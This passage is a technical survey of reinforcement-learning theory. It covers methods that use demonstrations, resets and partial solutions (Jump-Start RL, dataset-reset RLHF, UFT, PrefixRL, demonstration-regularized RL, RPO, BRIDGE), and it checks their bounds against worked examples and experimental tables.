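The baseline for comparison is ε-greedy exploration, in which the learner usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. If all estimates start at zero, every action is tied until the first reward, so the learner presses buttons at random. On a lock with two buttons, it needs 2ᴴ episodes on average to see a reward, and until then it cannot bring its shortfall below 0.5. Optimistic algorithms avoid this limit, but they need a measure of uncertainty for every estimate, which is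 hard to obtain from a neural network that takes camera images as input.

The guarantee for Jump-Start RL uses the state-only ratio C, which ignores how well the guide chooses actions. The analysed version, which matches an older method called Policy Search by Dynamic Programming, learns one step at a time from the end. Each step becomes a separate one-step problem, and the final shortfall is at most C times the sum of the shortfalls on these problems. With ε-greedy exploration this gives an error of order

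C · H^{7/3} · (S·A / T)^{1/3}

after T episodes. Halving the error takes eight times as many episodes, compared with four times for the bound with √T given earlier, which requires a more careful exploration rule.

The √T bound covers problems with a reward at every step. If the only reward comes at the end, as on the lock, the bound's factor of H^{5/2} drops to H^{3/2}. With C = 1, two states and two buttons, the bound then gives about 256,000 episodes to reach a shortfall of 0.5 on a 20-step lock and 2 million on a 40-step lock, ignoring constants. Pressing buttons at random takes about a million episodes for 20 steps and a trillion for 40.

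However, C can grow exponentially with the horizon, as sequence ratios do. A guide that presses the right button 80% of the time at every step reaches the last live state of the twenty-step lock in only 1.4% of episodes, which makes C about 69. Resetting directly to a recorded state avoids this problem because the learner always starts on the right path.

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up any object from a table. The results table shows success rates for cloning alone, for the online method QT-Opt with the demonstrations in its memory, and for QT-Opt with a cloned guide.

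| Demonstrations | Cloning alone | QT-Opt | QT-Opt with guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19% | 0% | 91% |
| 200 | 23% | 92% | 92% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 92% | 93% |
| 20,000 | 92% | 93% | 95% |

The guide had a clear advantage only with 20 demonstrations. With 200, storing the demonstrations in memory worked as well as using the guide, and with 20,000, imitation alone was nearly as good. On the harder task of picking up a particular object, the guide helped at every size, raising QT-Opt's success rate from 29% to 54% with 20 demonstrations. Choosing the handover point at random gave about the same final results as moving it steadily backwards, although learning was slower at first.

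A bad guide can be worse than having no guide. Uchendu and colleagues give the example of a guide that stands still in a small maze and holds the learner back until the guide controls less of each episode.

### Restarting from partial responses

For text, a reset only requires giving the model a prompt and the beginning of a response and letting it continue. Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) use such resets to train on preference feedback in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*. They first fit a reward model to M comparisons between responses from the fine-tuned model. In each of T rounds, the current model then continues N stored responses from randomly chosen cut points. The reward model scores the results, and they update the current model with a KL penalty of strength λ.

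They prove that this policy competes with any policy π⋆ that the fine-tuned model covers. Ignoring constants and some logarithms, its shortfall is at most

(√C_TR + √C_SFT) · κ · √(log|R| / M) + H·√C_ST · r_max · √(log|F| / N) + H^{3/2} · r_max · log C_ST / √T + λ · H · log C_ST

R is the set of candidate reward models, F is the set of candidate value functions, r_max is the largest total reward, and κ is the constant for flat preference probabilities. C_ST is the worst-case ratio between π⋆ and the fine-tuned model for state-action pairs, and C_TR is the same ratio for whole responses. C_SFT is the largest whole-response ratio for any policy the learner can reach under the KL penalty.

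The terms with N and T describe the search, and they are polynomial in H as long as π⋆ is well covered. The method needs only standard regression, not optimism. The reward model is the weaker part of the guarantee. A small λ and many rounds help the search, but they also let the policy drift towards responses unlike any in the reward model's training data.

Chang and colleagues set λ and T to reach an error of ε and, treating C_SFT as a constant, conclude that a polynomial number of comparisons is enough. But with H = 20, r_max = 1, C_ST = 12.5 and ε = 0.1, their settings allow a KL divergence of up to 2.8 × 10¹¹ in every state, which is no restriction, so C_SFT has to cover every response the model could give. With two choices per step, at least one response has a probability of 2⁻²⁰ or less, so C_SFT is at least a million and grows exponentially with length. They note that weaker coverage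 is enough when the candidate reward models cannot disagree much about unfamiliar responses. Without such a condition, resets make the search polynomial but do not make the number of human judgements polynomial.

The experiments used Pythia, a family of small open models from 2023. The main task was summarising Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged each summary against one written by a person. The practice responses started from random points in the human-written summaries, but the theorem assumes responses from the fine-tuned model.

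| Training method | Wins against human summary |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 31.6% |
| DPO (learns directly from the stored comparisons) | 52.6% |
| PPO (standard reinforcement learning) | 62.3% |
| PPO with resets | 70.2% |

The KL divergence from the fine-tuned model was similar with and without resets (16.8 and 16.3), so the improvement did not come from moving further from that model. With one training run per setting, the win rate was 61.7% when a quarter of the practice responses started from a reset and 68.5% when all of them did. On news articles, which were new to the model, the win rate was 12.0% with resets and 8.5% without. The method also did better than PPO on Anthropic's dialogue data at all three model sizes, from 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

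### Partial solutions as hints

A reasoning problem with one graded answer is closer to the lock. In *UFT*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025) describe solving such a problem as following a path down a tree. At each of H levels the model chooses one of B continuations, and it receives a reward only at the bottom. They prove that for any reinforcement-learning algorithm without hints, there is a tree on which it must try at least B^H/4 complete paths to reach a 50% success rate on a single attempt. If the tree has K correct paths, the minimum is B^H/(4K).

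UFT, short for unified fine-tuning, gives the model the beginning of a correct solution as a hint. If the length of the hint is uniformly random, the number of complete paths needed for a 50% success rate is at most of order

B · H⁵ · (log B)² / Δ²,

where Δ is the reward gap between a correct answer and the best incorrect one. The exact claim about the horizon is therefore that the number of attempts grows as H⁵ instead of B^H, for a problem whose solution the trainer already has.

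The formal theorem's bound has large constants. For the twenty-step lock, the bound is about 3 trillion attempts, while trying every sequence takes about a million. The upper bound for learning with hints falls below the lower bound for learning without them only when the lock has at least 49 steps. The theorem also assumes a separate set of parameters for every node of the tree, so what the model learns at one node does not carry over to any other.

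UFT's training objective also includes an imitation term that rewards the model for giving high probability to the hint. The theorem requires the weight on this term to be very small, and the proof never uses the term to speed up learning, so the polynomial bound comes from the hints alone.

In the experiments, the hints came from human-written solutions and got shorter until they disappeared after 300 of the 500 training steps. Liu and colleagues trained five small models on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics or logic puzzles and tested them on nine benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. R³ is an earlier method that uses hints of random length throughout training and has no imitation term.

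| Model | Cloning | RL | Cloning, then RL | R³ | UFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4.5 | 3.3 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9.4 | 16.1 | 11.7 | 18.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.3 | 32.2 | 17.3 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.9 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

UFT scored highest for three of the five models. For the largest Qwen model, plain reinforcement learning was slightly better, and cloning the solutions first nearly halved its accuracy. That model could already find correct answers by itself, so it had little need for the demonstrations. R³ did best for the larger Llama model, which could not find correct answers by itself, although every method scored very low.

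### PrefixRL and its theorems

*Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops the imitation term. Its method, PrefixRL, takes the beginning, or prefix, of each correct solution and adds it to the problem. The model trains on both the prefixed and the original problems, but it learns only from the text it generates, not from the prefix tokens.

Training on prefixed problems alongside the originals does not pull the model away from the original goal if every recorded solution is correct and a single policy μ in the model's class reproduces all of them with certainty. Under these assumptions, the consistency theorem shows that any policy that maximises the average reward over the prefixed and original problems together also maximises it on the originals. The policy μ earns the full reward of 1 on every problem of either kind, so any other policy that matches its total must also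 earn 1 on every original.

Without such a policy, the result can fail. Suppose the model can represent only two policies, and each original problem has three prefixed versions. Policy P solves 60% of the original problems and 10% of the prefixed ones, while policy Q solves 50% of the originals and all the prefixed ones. The expected reward over an original problem and its three prefixed versions is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 for P and 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 for Q, so training on the mixture favours Q, although P is better at the original problems. The theorem also covers only exact maximisers, so it gives no guarantee for a model partway through training.

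The second theorem bounds the shortfall. In the version that Setlur and colleagues analyse, the learner starts from random points in the recorded solutions, estimates the value of each next token from N completions, and updates its policy T times. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of its policies falls short of the best by at most

√(2 · KL(μ ‖ π₀) / T) + 45 · √(log(4T|F|/δ) / N),

where π₀ is the starting model. Better coverage of the recorded solutions by π₀ therefore means fewer updates.

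The proof omits a factor that depends on length, because it averages the gaps over the H steps, whereas Kakade and Langford's lemma sums them. On the twenty-step lock, a learner that presses at random has a shortfall of almost 1 but an average gap of 0.05. With the sum restored and KL measured over the whole solution, the bound is still polynomial, but its terms become √(2H·KL/T) and 45H·√(log(4T|F|/δ)/N). On the lock, KL is 20 × log 2 ≈ 13.9, so bringing the first term down to 0.1 takes about 55,000 updates. The published formula, with KL averaged over steps, gives 139 updates for a lock of any length.

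Setlur and colleagues also argue that KL(μ ‖ π₀) is small when the solutions come from π₀ itself. If finding a solution took at most R attempts, they estimate the divergence at about log R, which is 6.9 for a thousand attempts. But that estimate applies to a policy that gives varied correct solutions in the same proportions as π₀ does. The theorem's μ repeats one particular solution word for word, so its divergence is the negative log-probability of that text under π₀. For 10,000 tokens with a typical probability of 0.75 each, this is about 2,900.

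Even as published, the bound is far from practical training. Reducing its second term to 0.1 takes more than two million completions per update, whereas the experiments used about a thousand.

The third result separates PrefixRL from ordinary reinforcement learning in the worst case. The task is to guess a hidden string of H binary digits, which is the same problem as the blind lock. If the string is random, any learner without the recorded solution has an expected shortfall of at least 1 − (TN + 2)/2^{H−1} after TN episodes. With 100 digits, this bound is still essentially 1 after a billion episodes. PrefixRL needs only polynomially many episodes, but its data contain the hidden string itself, and behaviour cloning would solve the task from a single copy of that string. The result therefore shows that having the solution helps, but not that practising from prefixes is better than copying.

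### Gains on problems without prefixes

The case against copying comes from the experiments. Setlur and colleagues chose 1,000 competition mathematics problems that a version of Llama 3.1 8B, already trained to reason at length, failed to solve in 512 attempts each. They kept sampling until the model had solved each problem once, then cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. This produced 3,000 prefixed problems to go with the 1,000 originals.

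The strongest alternative was to fine-tune on the same solutions and then run reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same training reward with half the computation, even counting the computation used to find the solutions. Its final accuracy on the original problems was more than 45 percentage points higher than the alternative's and over three times as high. With Qwen3 4B, the advantage was 30 points. The gains also carried over to new problems. Llama's single-attempt accuracy rose from 38.2% to 61.3% on the 2025 AIME competition and from 29.2% to 49.4% on the HMMT competition.

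Fine-tuning on one solution per problem made the model's outputs much less varied. Its success rate within 64 attempts began to fall after about 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, as it kept repeating what it could already do. PrefixRL kept most of the variety. Fine-tuning on more solutions might have done less damage, but collecting them would have taken more work up front, so the comparison applies only to cloning from few demonstrations.

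In a separate test, the model trained only on prefixed problems, but its accuracy on the original problems also rose. Setlur and colleagues call this back-generalization. Accuracy improved first near the prefix lengths used in training, then at shorter ones, and finally with no prefix. When all the prefixes were very long, accuracy improved more slowly, but the gain was still measurable after 800 steps.

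None of the theorems explains this. If a model learned separately in every state, practising the end of a solution could not change how it begins one, but in a neural network the same parameters produce both. The model did more than memorise the prefixes. On one problem, about 90% of its responses initially used the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which appeared in many of the prefixes. During training it gradually switched to an approach that had appeared in under 2% of its early responses. It made the same switch when it had no prefix.

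A test with two similar network problems and one geometry problem suggests that the prefix has to be relevant. Ordinary reinforcement learning on one network problem raised success within four attempts to 18%. When the prompt also contained the other network problem and its solution, success rose to 63%, and success on that other problem rose to 60%, although the model had not practised it. Adding an unrelated problem gave no such benefit. Three problems are too few to establish the mechanism or measure the size of its effect.

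### The cost of resets and traces

A reset takes little compute when the model only writes text, because it only has to read the prefix again. Resets are harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent that resumes halfway through a task needs a saved copy of the files as they were at that point. A live website or a conversation with a person cannot return to an earlier state. Chang and colleagues suggest letting the fine-tuned model act until the handover point, as in Jump-Start RL, but the learner then reaches good states only as often as that model does.

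The bounds also don't count the work needed to find the recorded solutions, or traces. In the hidden-string example, a starting model that guesses at random would need about 10³⁰ attempts to find the 100-digit string. UFT and the summarisation experiments use answers that people have already written.

The PrefixRL experiments do count the compute used to find solutions, so their twofold saving needs another explanation. Part of the explanation is that the model can reuse a stored solution. Suppose the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. With the settings used for ordinary reinforcement learning, it makes about 410 attempts at each problem during the run. If its success rate stays the same, it has a 34% chance of ever getting a reward on that problem, and it then uses the successful attempt for a single update. Finding a solution before training takes 1,000 attempts on average,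 but the model can then practise from that solution throughout training.

Another model can also supply the traces. Prefixes from Qwen3 4B helped Llama about as much as Llama's own, and they took less computation to find. When Llama supplied traces for Qwen, it needed more attempts to produce correct solutions, and these helped Qwen less.

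## Penalising departures from the imitated policy

A learner that practises from an expert's recorded states can still drift away from the expert's actions. One way to prevent this is to clone the expert first, then practise for reward with a penalty for every departure from the clone. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* calculates how many fewer episodes the learner needs with this method.

During practice, the learner looks for the policy with the highest penalised value,

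V_λ(π) = V(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ clone),

where KL is the divergence over whole trajectories and λ sets the price of departing from the clone. At λ = 0 this is ordinary reinforcement learning. As λ grows, the best penalised policy moves towards the clone. The penalty applies only during training, so what counts at the end is the ordinary value V.

### The central inequality

Three quantities determine the result. The expert's gap ε_E is the amount by which the expert falls short of the best policy. The cloning error K is KL(expert ‖ clone). The optimisation error ε_RL is the amount by which the learner's final policy π̂ falls short of the highest penalised value. The paper proves that

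V(π⋆) − V(π̂) ≤ ε_E + ε_RL + λK.

The proof takes a few lines. By definition, the expert's value is V_λ(expert) + λK. The learner's value is at least V_λ(π̂), because the penalty is never negative. Subtracting gives

V(expert) − V(π̂) ≤ V_λ(expert) − V_λ(π̂) + λK.

The learner could have chosen the expert's policy, so V_λ(expert) exceeds V_λ(π̂) by at most ε_RL. Adding the expert's gap ε_E completes the proof.

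The argument uses K, which smoothing keeps finite, and not the clone's reward. The inequality also holds for a starting policy not obtained by cloning, provided K is small.

### Choosing the penalty

A larger λ increases the term λK, but it also makes the penalised problem easier to solve. The number of practice episodes needed grows like 1/(λε_RL), compared with 1/ε² for an unpenalised learner aiming for an error of ε.

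Suppose the learner can accept a total error of ε beyond the expert's gap, so that ε_RL + λK = ε. The number of episodes is lowest when the product of λ and ε_RL is highest. Since ε_RL and λK have a fixed sum, their product is highest when they are equal, which gives

λ = ε_RL / K.

In the twenty-step lock example, the smoothed clone has K = 20 × log(402/401) ≈ 0.05 after 400 demonstrations and opens the lock in 95% of episodes. With ε_RL = 0.01, the best λ is 0.2, so the factor 1/(λε_RL) is 500, compared with 10,000 for the factor 1/ε² at ε = 0.01.

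That comparison overstates the penalty's benefit, because the guaranteed error is now 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Without a penalty, a learner with a target error of 0.02 has a factor of 2,500, so at equal error the penalty reduces the factor fivefold. In general, the factor is 4K/ε² with the penalty and 1/ε² without it, so the penalty helps only when K is below 1/4, all else being equal.

The next table shows the trade-off on the lock. The best penalised policy multiplies the clone's odds of success by e^(1/λ), so its actual loss is easy to calculate.

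| λ | Guaranteed loss λK | Actual loss | Factor 1/(0.01 × λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.044 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | almost 0 | 10,000 |

The smoothed clone itself loses 0.049. Plain copying loses nothing on the lock, so here practice only repairs the damage that smoothing did.

### Why a penalised problem takes fewer episodes

In each state, the best penalised policy reweights the clone:

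π(a | s) ∝ clone(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / λ),

where Q(s, a) is the penalised value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. A small error in Q therefore shifts the probabilities slightly and does not flip the choice from one action to another.

Suppose the clone presses two buttons equally often. Their true rewards are 0.50 and 0.45, but the learner's estimates swap the two. Without a penalty, the learner always presses the worse button and loses 0.05 in reward. With λ = 1, it presses the better button 48.75% of the time, compared with 51.25% under the penalised optimum, and its penalised value is only 0.00125 below the optimal value.

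In a one-step problem, an error of Δ in the estimates causes a loss of at most Δ²/(2λ). After n episodes the error is of order 1/√n, so the loss is of order 1/(λn), and the learner reaches a loss of ε after about 1/(λε) episodes. Without a penalty, the loss can be as large as the error itself, so the learner needs about 1/ε² episodes. However, the penalised policy in the example still presses the worse button about half the time, which the term λK accounts for.

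A learner also needs an algorithm that takes advantage of the squared error. An earlier one, UCBVI-Ent, needed order 1/ε² episodes despite the penalty, so demonstrations gave it no speed-up. Its successor, UCBVI-Ent+, follows an optimistic policy, but in most episodes it picks one step at random and there takes the action whose value is most uncertain. This makes it test actions that the optimistic policy avoids. It stops when its own upper bound on the remaining shortfall drops below the target. The paper proves that it needs about

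H⁵S²A / (λε)

episodes with finitely many states and actions. A version for linear problems with d features needs about H⁵d²/(λε).

### Where the factor 1/N comes from

The remaining quantity is K, which depends on the number of demonstrations N. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in some state, and the demonstrations visit that state n times at a given step. The smoothed clone gives the expert's action a probability of (n + 1)/(n + A), so the divergence there is log((n + A)/(n + 1)), or roughly (A − 1)/n. If the expert reaches the state with probability p, then n is about Np, and the state contributes

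p · (A − 1) / (Np) = (A − 1) / N.

The probability p cancels because a rarely visited state has fewer recordings but also gets less weight. Summing over the S states and H steps gives K ≈ HS(A − 1)/N.

The paper proves a bound of the same order for every expert, including those that act at random. For N ≥ A, with probability at least 1 − δ,

K ≤ 6SAH · log(2e⁴N) · log(12HN²/δ) / N + 18AH / N.

It also proves that, for the hardest experts, no method can improve on order SAH/N by more than logarithmic factors. The constants in the guarantee are loose, though. On the lock with a visible dead end, guaranteeing K = 0.05 with δ = 5% takes about eight million demonstrations, while the actual clone reaches that K with 400.

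In linear problems, d replaces SA in the main term. The expert's log-probabilities must then be linear in the features, which rules out an expert that always takes the highest-valued action. A tiny change in such an expert's weights could switch its action, so the learner could not recover its policy reliably.

To obtain the final rates, the paper assumes that the expert is within ε/2 of the best policy and gives ε/4 each to ε_RL and λK. The penalty is then λ = ε/(4K), which is about Nε/(4SAH). Substituting this into the episode counts gives, up to constants and logarithms,

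H⁶S³A² / (Nε²) episodes in finite problems, and H⁶d³ / (Nε²) in linear ones.

Twice as many demonstrations halve K, which doubles the affordable penalty and halves the number of episodes.

This guarantee improves on the alternatives only in a narrow range. Exploring from scratch takes about H³SA/ε² episodes, so the new bound is lower only if N exceeds H³S²A. But if the expert is deterministic, the paper shows that the clone's value is within about H²SA/N of the expert's, so imitation alone is enough once N reaches H²SA/ε.

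With H = 20, S = A = 2 and an error of 0.01 out of a possible 20, the useful range runs from 64,000 to 160,000 demonstrations. Even at the top of that range, the bound on practice episodes is only 2.5 times lower than the bound for exploring from scratch. At 100,000 demonstrations the bound is about 200 million practice episodes, whereas 60,000 more demonstrations would make practice unnecessary. By these bounds, practice takes less effort only if collecting one demonstration takes more effort than running about 3,000 episodes. The high powers of H and S may come from the proof rather than the problem, in which case the true range would be wider.

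### Why this does not break the worst-case limit

The number of episodes in this result shrinks towards zero as N grows. Yet Xie and colleagues proved that a learner with a reference policy needs at least order H³S·min{C*, A}/ε² episodes in the worst case.

The two results concern different tasks. Xie and colleagues give the learner the reference policy itself. If that policy were already within ε of the best, the learner could return it without running any episodes, so their limit can apply only to references with a larger shortfall, which the learner has to improve on. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* assumes an expert within ε/2 of the best and gives the learner only recordings of it, so the learner has to recover a policy that is already good enough.

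The accounting differs as well, because the rate above treats the N demonstrations as given and counts only practice episodes.

In Xie and colleagues' hard problem, the reference picks uniformly among several options, and more recordings of it do not help. With four options at each of 20 steps, the divergence from the best policy to the reference is 20 × log 4 ≈ 27.7, even if the learner clones the reference perfectly. The central inequality still holds when the best policy replaces the expert, but keeping ε_RL and λK at 0.01 each then makes the factor 1/(λε_RL) about 277,000, compared with 10,000 for a learner without a penalty.

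### Comparisons drawn from the clone

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* extends the method to preference feedback in four steps:

1. The learner clones the expert from N demonstrations.
2. It runs the clone to produce M pairs of trajectories, and a judge picks the better one in each pair.
3. It fits a reward to these judgements by maximum likelihood.
4. It practises in the environment, without seeing any true rewards, and maximises the fitted reward minus the penalty.

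This is a simplified version of the method used to train chatbots. The judge finishes before practice begins, which suits human feedback because collecting it is slow and expensive.

The learner risks finding trajectories whose reward the fitted model overestimates. Earlier methods for fixed datasets guarded against this with explicit pessimism. For example, some planned for the worst reward consistent with the data, which is hard to compute for large models.

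Here the KL penalty does the same job. Let v be the variance of the fitted reward's error over the clone's trajectories, and let D be KL(learner ‖ clone). The paper shows that errors in the fitted reward can favour the learner over the clone by at most

√(2vD) + HD/3 ≤ 2HD/3 + 3v/(2H).

The first term on the right grows as the learner moves away from the clone, but the penalty λD grows faster if λ is at least H. Exploiting the errors therefore never pays for itself. The second term shrinks as the judge compares more pairs. The full guarantee, for λ ≥ H, is

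V(π⋆) − V(π̂) ≤ 3(ε_E + ε_RL) + 9v/H + (λ + 4H)K.

The condition on λ is essential, as a one-step problem with rewards between 0 and 1 shows. The condition there becomes λ ≥ 1. The clone gives a worthless response with probability 0.1%, but the fitted reward for that response is 1. Every other response has a true and fitted reward of 0.5. The best penalised policy gives the worthless response 0.16% of the time with λ = 1 and 96% of the time with λ = 0.05.

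To bring the total error down to ε, the theorem sets two conditions on the data, up to constants and logarithms:

- at least H²SA/ε demonstrations, which keep K small enough for λ ≥ H to be affordable
- at least κSA/ε comparisons, where κ is the constant for flat preference probabilities.

In linear problems, d replaces SA in both. If the conditions hold and the expert is within ε/15 of the best policy, the learner needs no more practice episodes than it would with true rewards, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The guarantee also involves no concentrability coefficient, because the learner stays close to the policy that generated the comparisons.

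The condition on the number of comparisons appears to use κ where it should use κ², because the supporting bound on the fitted reward's error contains κ² and nothing in the proof reduces this to κ. Under the Bradley–Terry model, κ is about 5 × 10⁸ when an episode's reward can reach 20. With S = A = 2 and ε = 0.5, the stated condition then requires about 4 × 10⁹ comparisons and the corrected one about 2 × 10¹⁸. If the total reward is at most 1, κ is only about 5.

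### When imitation would have been enough

The paper acknowledges that its first data condition can make comparisons and practice unnecessary. If the expert is deterministic, H²SA/ε demonstrations already bring the clone within order ε of the best policy. The same is true of an exactly optimal stochastic expert, if the learner uses the plain cloning method of Rajaraman and colleagues. The case for the paper's method therefore rests on experts that are both stochastic and slightly suboptimal. For these experts, the paper says, imitation gets only within order √ε of the best policy (0.1 when ε = 0.01).

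However, √ε is a limit of the inequality that the paper applies here, not of imitation. That inequality takes no account of the expert being nearly optimal. A sharper one from the same paper gives a better answer, most simply when transitions are deterministic, as in text generation. No trajectory can then earn more than V(π⋆), so every trajectory has a shortfall between 0 and H. Let x be the clone's average shortfall. The variance of the shortfall is at most Hx, and the sharper inequality gives

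x ≤ ε_E + √(2HxK) + HK/3.

Since √(2HxK) is at most x/2 + HK, rearranging gives

x ≤ 2ε_E + (8/3)HK.

The proof of the preference result uses ε_E ≤ ε/15 and HK ≤ ε/20. Under these conditions x is at most 0.27ε, so the clone meets the target before the judge has compared anything. (A similar argument with larger constants covers random transitions.)

When transitions are deterministic and λ is at least H, the best penalised policy keeps the probability of every trajectory within a factor of e ≈ 2.7 of its probability under the clone, so it can reduce the clone's failure rate by at most that factor. On the lock, the total reward is at most 1, so the same limit applies at λ = 1. In that row of the table, the loss falls from 0.049 to 0.018.

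For stochastic, slightly suboptimal experts, the case that remains open is the one with fewer demonstrations, where HK is larger than ε and the clone is not yet good enough. In this case, the result for true rewards still guarantees improvement through practice because it permits any λ, but the result for preferences does not apply because it would need a penalty too strong for the target error.

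### An imitation term inside preference optimisation

If the penalty has to be weak, something else must protect the learner from errors in the fitted reward. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, show that imitation can do this in a different way. They work with a fixed set of comparisons and treat each response as a single action. Their starting point is explicitly pessimistic. The learner chooses its policy π, and an adversary then chooses the reward r that makes this policy look worst while still fitting the comparisons:

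max over π, min over r: η · [average r under π − average r under a baseline − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L(r)

L(r) is the average negative log-likelihood of the recorded judgements, so it penalises the adversary for choosing a reward that contradicts them. The weight η sets how much lowering the learner's score counts in the adversary's objective. The baseline is needed because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards.

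This looks impractical, since it seems to require a new adversarial reward for every policy. Liu and colleagues simplify it in three steps:

1. They swap the order, so that the reward comes first and the policy responds to it.
2. For a given r, the best response is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/λ).
3. They invert this relation to write the reward in terms of the policy, as r = λ log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels.

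The adversary's problem then becomes a single minimisation over policies:

minimise over π: L(λ log(π/π_ref)) + ηλ · average of −log π(y | x) over baseline responses y

Liu and colleagues' regularised preference optimisation (RPO) combines the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, with the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss. If the baseline is the preferred responses in the dataset, the method amounts to running DPO while continuing to imitate those responses.

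The imitation term matters because the DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of the two responses. Suppose the probability of the preferred response drops from 10% to 1% and that of the rejected one from 10% to 0.01%. The DPO loss improves, although almost all the probability is now on responses that nobody compared. Changing λ rescales the gradient from each pair without altering its direction. The imitation term adds a separate gradient that raises the probability of the preferred response.

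Liu and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, a, b and c, which have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10% under the reference policy. The only comparison in the data prefers a to b. DPO drives the probability of b to zero but leaves the split between a and c undetermined, so a policy that gives the worthless response c half the time still minimises its loss. With the imitation term, the only solution is to give a every time. Imitating the winner and ignoring the comparison would have the same result, so the example shows a weakness of DPO but doesn't show that the combined objective is better than imitation alone.

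Their theorem compares the learner with any policy π that the comparisons cover. With N comparisons, rewards between 0 and R, and λ = 1/√N, the shortfall is with high probability at most of order

[(1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · √(log(|R|/δ)) + KL(π ‖ π_ref)] / √N,

where |R| here stands for the number of candidate reward models. The coefficient C measures how badly the candidates can misjudge π relative to the baseline, compared with their typical error on the recorded pairs. The KL term is the λK of the central inequality with λ = 1/√N. At N = 60,000 this λ is only 0.004, so the adversarial reward, and not the KL penalty, provides most of the protection.

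The guarantee weakens quickly as R grows, because the factor (1 + e^R)² rises from about 14 at R = 1 to about 22,000 at R = 5. With a million candidate rewards, C = 1 and δ = 5%, the theorem's main term falls to a tenth of the reward range after roughly 500,000 comparisons when R = 1 and 50 billion when R = 5. The guarantee is also only relative to policies that the comparisons cover, so it does not ensure that the policy will find a much better kind of response that never appears in the data.

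The swap in the first step also relies on the set of candidate rewards being convex or having a slightly weaker property. A set is convex if any weighted average of two candidates is also a candidate. Linear reward models satisfy this, but the average of two neural networks' outputs generally cannot be produced by a single network of the same size. For language models, the link between the pessimistic problem and the simple loss is therefore an idealisation.

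The theorem also does not require a good baseline. The baseline can be any policy that the comparisons cover well, including the initial model. The imitation term works by keeping probability on responses that the data are informative about, and unlike a demonstration, it need not convey an expert's knowledge.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on two chat models of about seven billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma. They used the preferred responses as the baseline and kept the other DPO settings unchanged. As intended, the preferred responses stayed noticeably more probable during training than under DPO. The table shows scores on two standard tests of chat quality, both judged by GPT-4.

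| Test and model | Before | DPO | DPO with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (out of 10), Mistral | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10), Gemma | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Mistral | 7.2% | 21.2% | 23.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Gemma | 8.4% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

The AlpacaEval figures are length-corrected win rates against a version of GPT-4. Most of the improvement comes from DPO, and the imitation term adds a little in every row. In direct comparisons on 150 held-out prompts, the model with the imitation term beat the DPO model 56% of the time for Mistral and 54% for Gemma. The standard error with 150 prompts is about four percentage points, so neither result is clearly different from a tie. The main experiments also don't include a model trained only to imitate the preferred responses, so they don't show how much of the gain over the starting model required preference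 comparisons.

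## Narrowing the search before asking for preferences

A KL penalty discourages departures from the clone, while BRIDGE, a method by Macuglia and colleagues, rules out large ones. It uses the demonstrations to define a set of policies around the clone, and the judge compares only policies in that set. Bayesian methods instead treat demonstrations as evidence that makes some policies more probable than others, without ruling any out. With either BRIDGE or a Bayesian method, the learner should need fewer comparisons because it has fewer plausible policies to tell apart.

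### A ball around the clone

BRIDGE starts by cloning the expert from n demonstrations. It also estimates the transition probabilities by counting how often each action led to each next state. It then measures how far other policies are from the clone with the Hellinger distance D, which compares the probabilities P(τ) and Q(τ) that two policies give to each trajectory τ:

D² = 1 − Σ_τ √(P(τ) · Q(τ))

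The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no trajectory in common. Macuglia and colleagues show that, for two deterministic policies in the same environment, D² is the probability that an episode reaches a state where the policies choose different actions.

BRIDGE keeps every policy within a radius r of the clone, a set that mathematicians call a ball. Suppose the learner knows the transitions, and the expert is deterministic and uses the same rule at every step. The ball then contains the expert with probability at least 1 − δ if

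r² = 6S · log(A/δ) / n.

As an example, take one-step episodes that start in one of ten equally likely states. Each state has two buttons, one of which earns a reward of 1, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic policies. With δ = 5%, the ball shrinks as follows:

| Demonstrations | Share of episodes in which a policy may differ from the clone | Policies left |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 1,024 |
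| 500 | 44% | 386 |
| 1,000 | 22% | 56 |
| 2,500 | 9% | 1 |

With 1,000 demonstrations, a policy can differ from the clone in at most two of the ten states, which leaves 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 policies.

If the learner also has to estimate the transitions, the radius becomes

r = [a + b · (1 + √(H · (1 + 2a / (γ_min · √n))))] / √n,

where a = √(4S · log(2A/δ)) and b = √(4S²A · log(2nH/δ)). The new quantity γ_min concerns the state-action pairs that the expert visits at all. It is the probability of the rarest one at any step. The radius still shrinks like 1/√n, apart from a logarithm, but from a much larger starting value.

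### Choosing what to compare

The judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, and the learner knows the reward's d features but not their weights. In each of T rounds, the learner does the following:

1. It estimates the weights by maximum likelihood from the judgements so far.
2. It sets aside any policy in the ball that is clearly worse than another one there, allowing for the uncertainty in its estimates.
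3. From the remaining policies, it picks the pair whose comparison is most uncertain.
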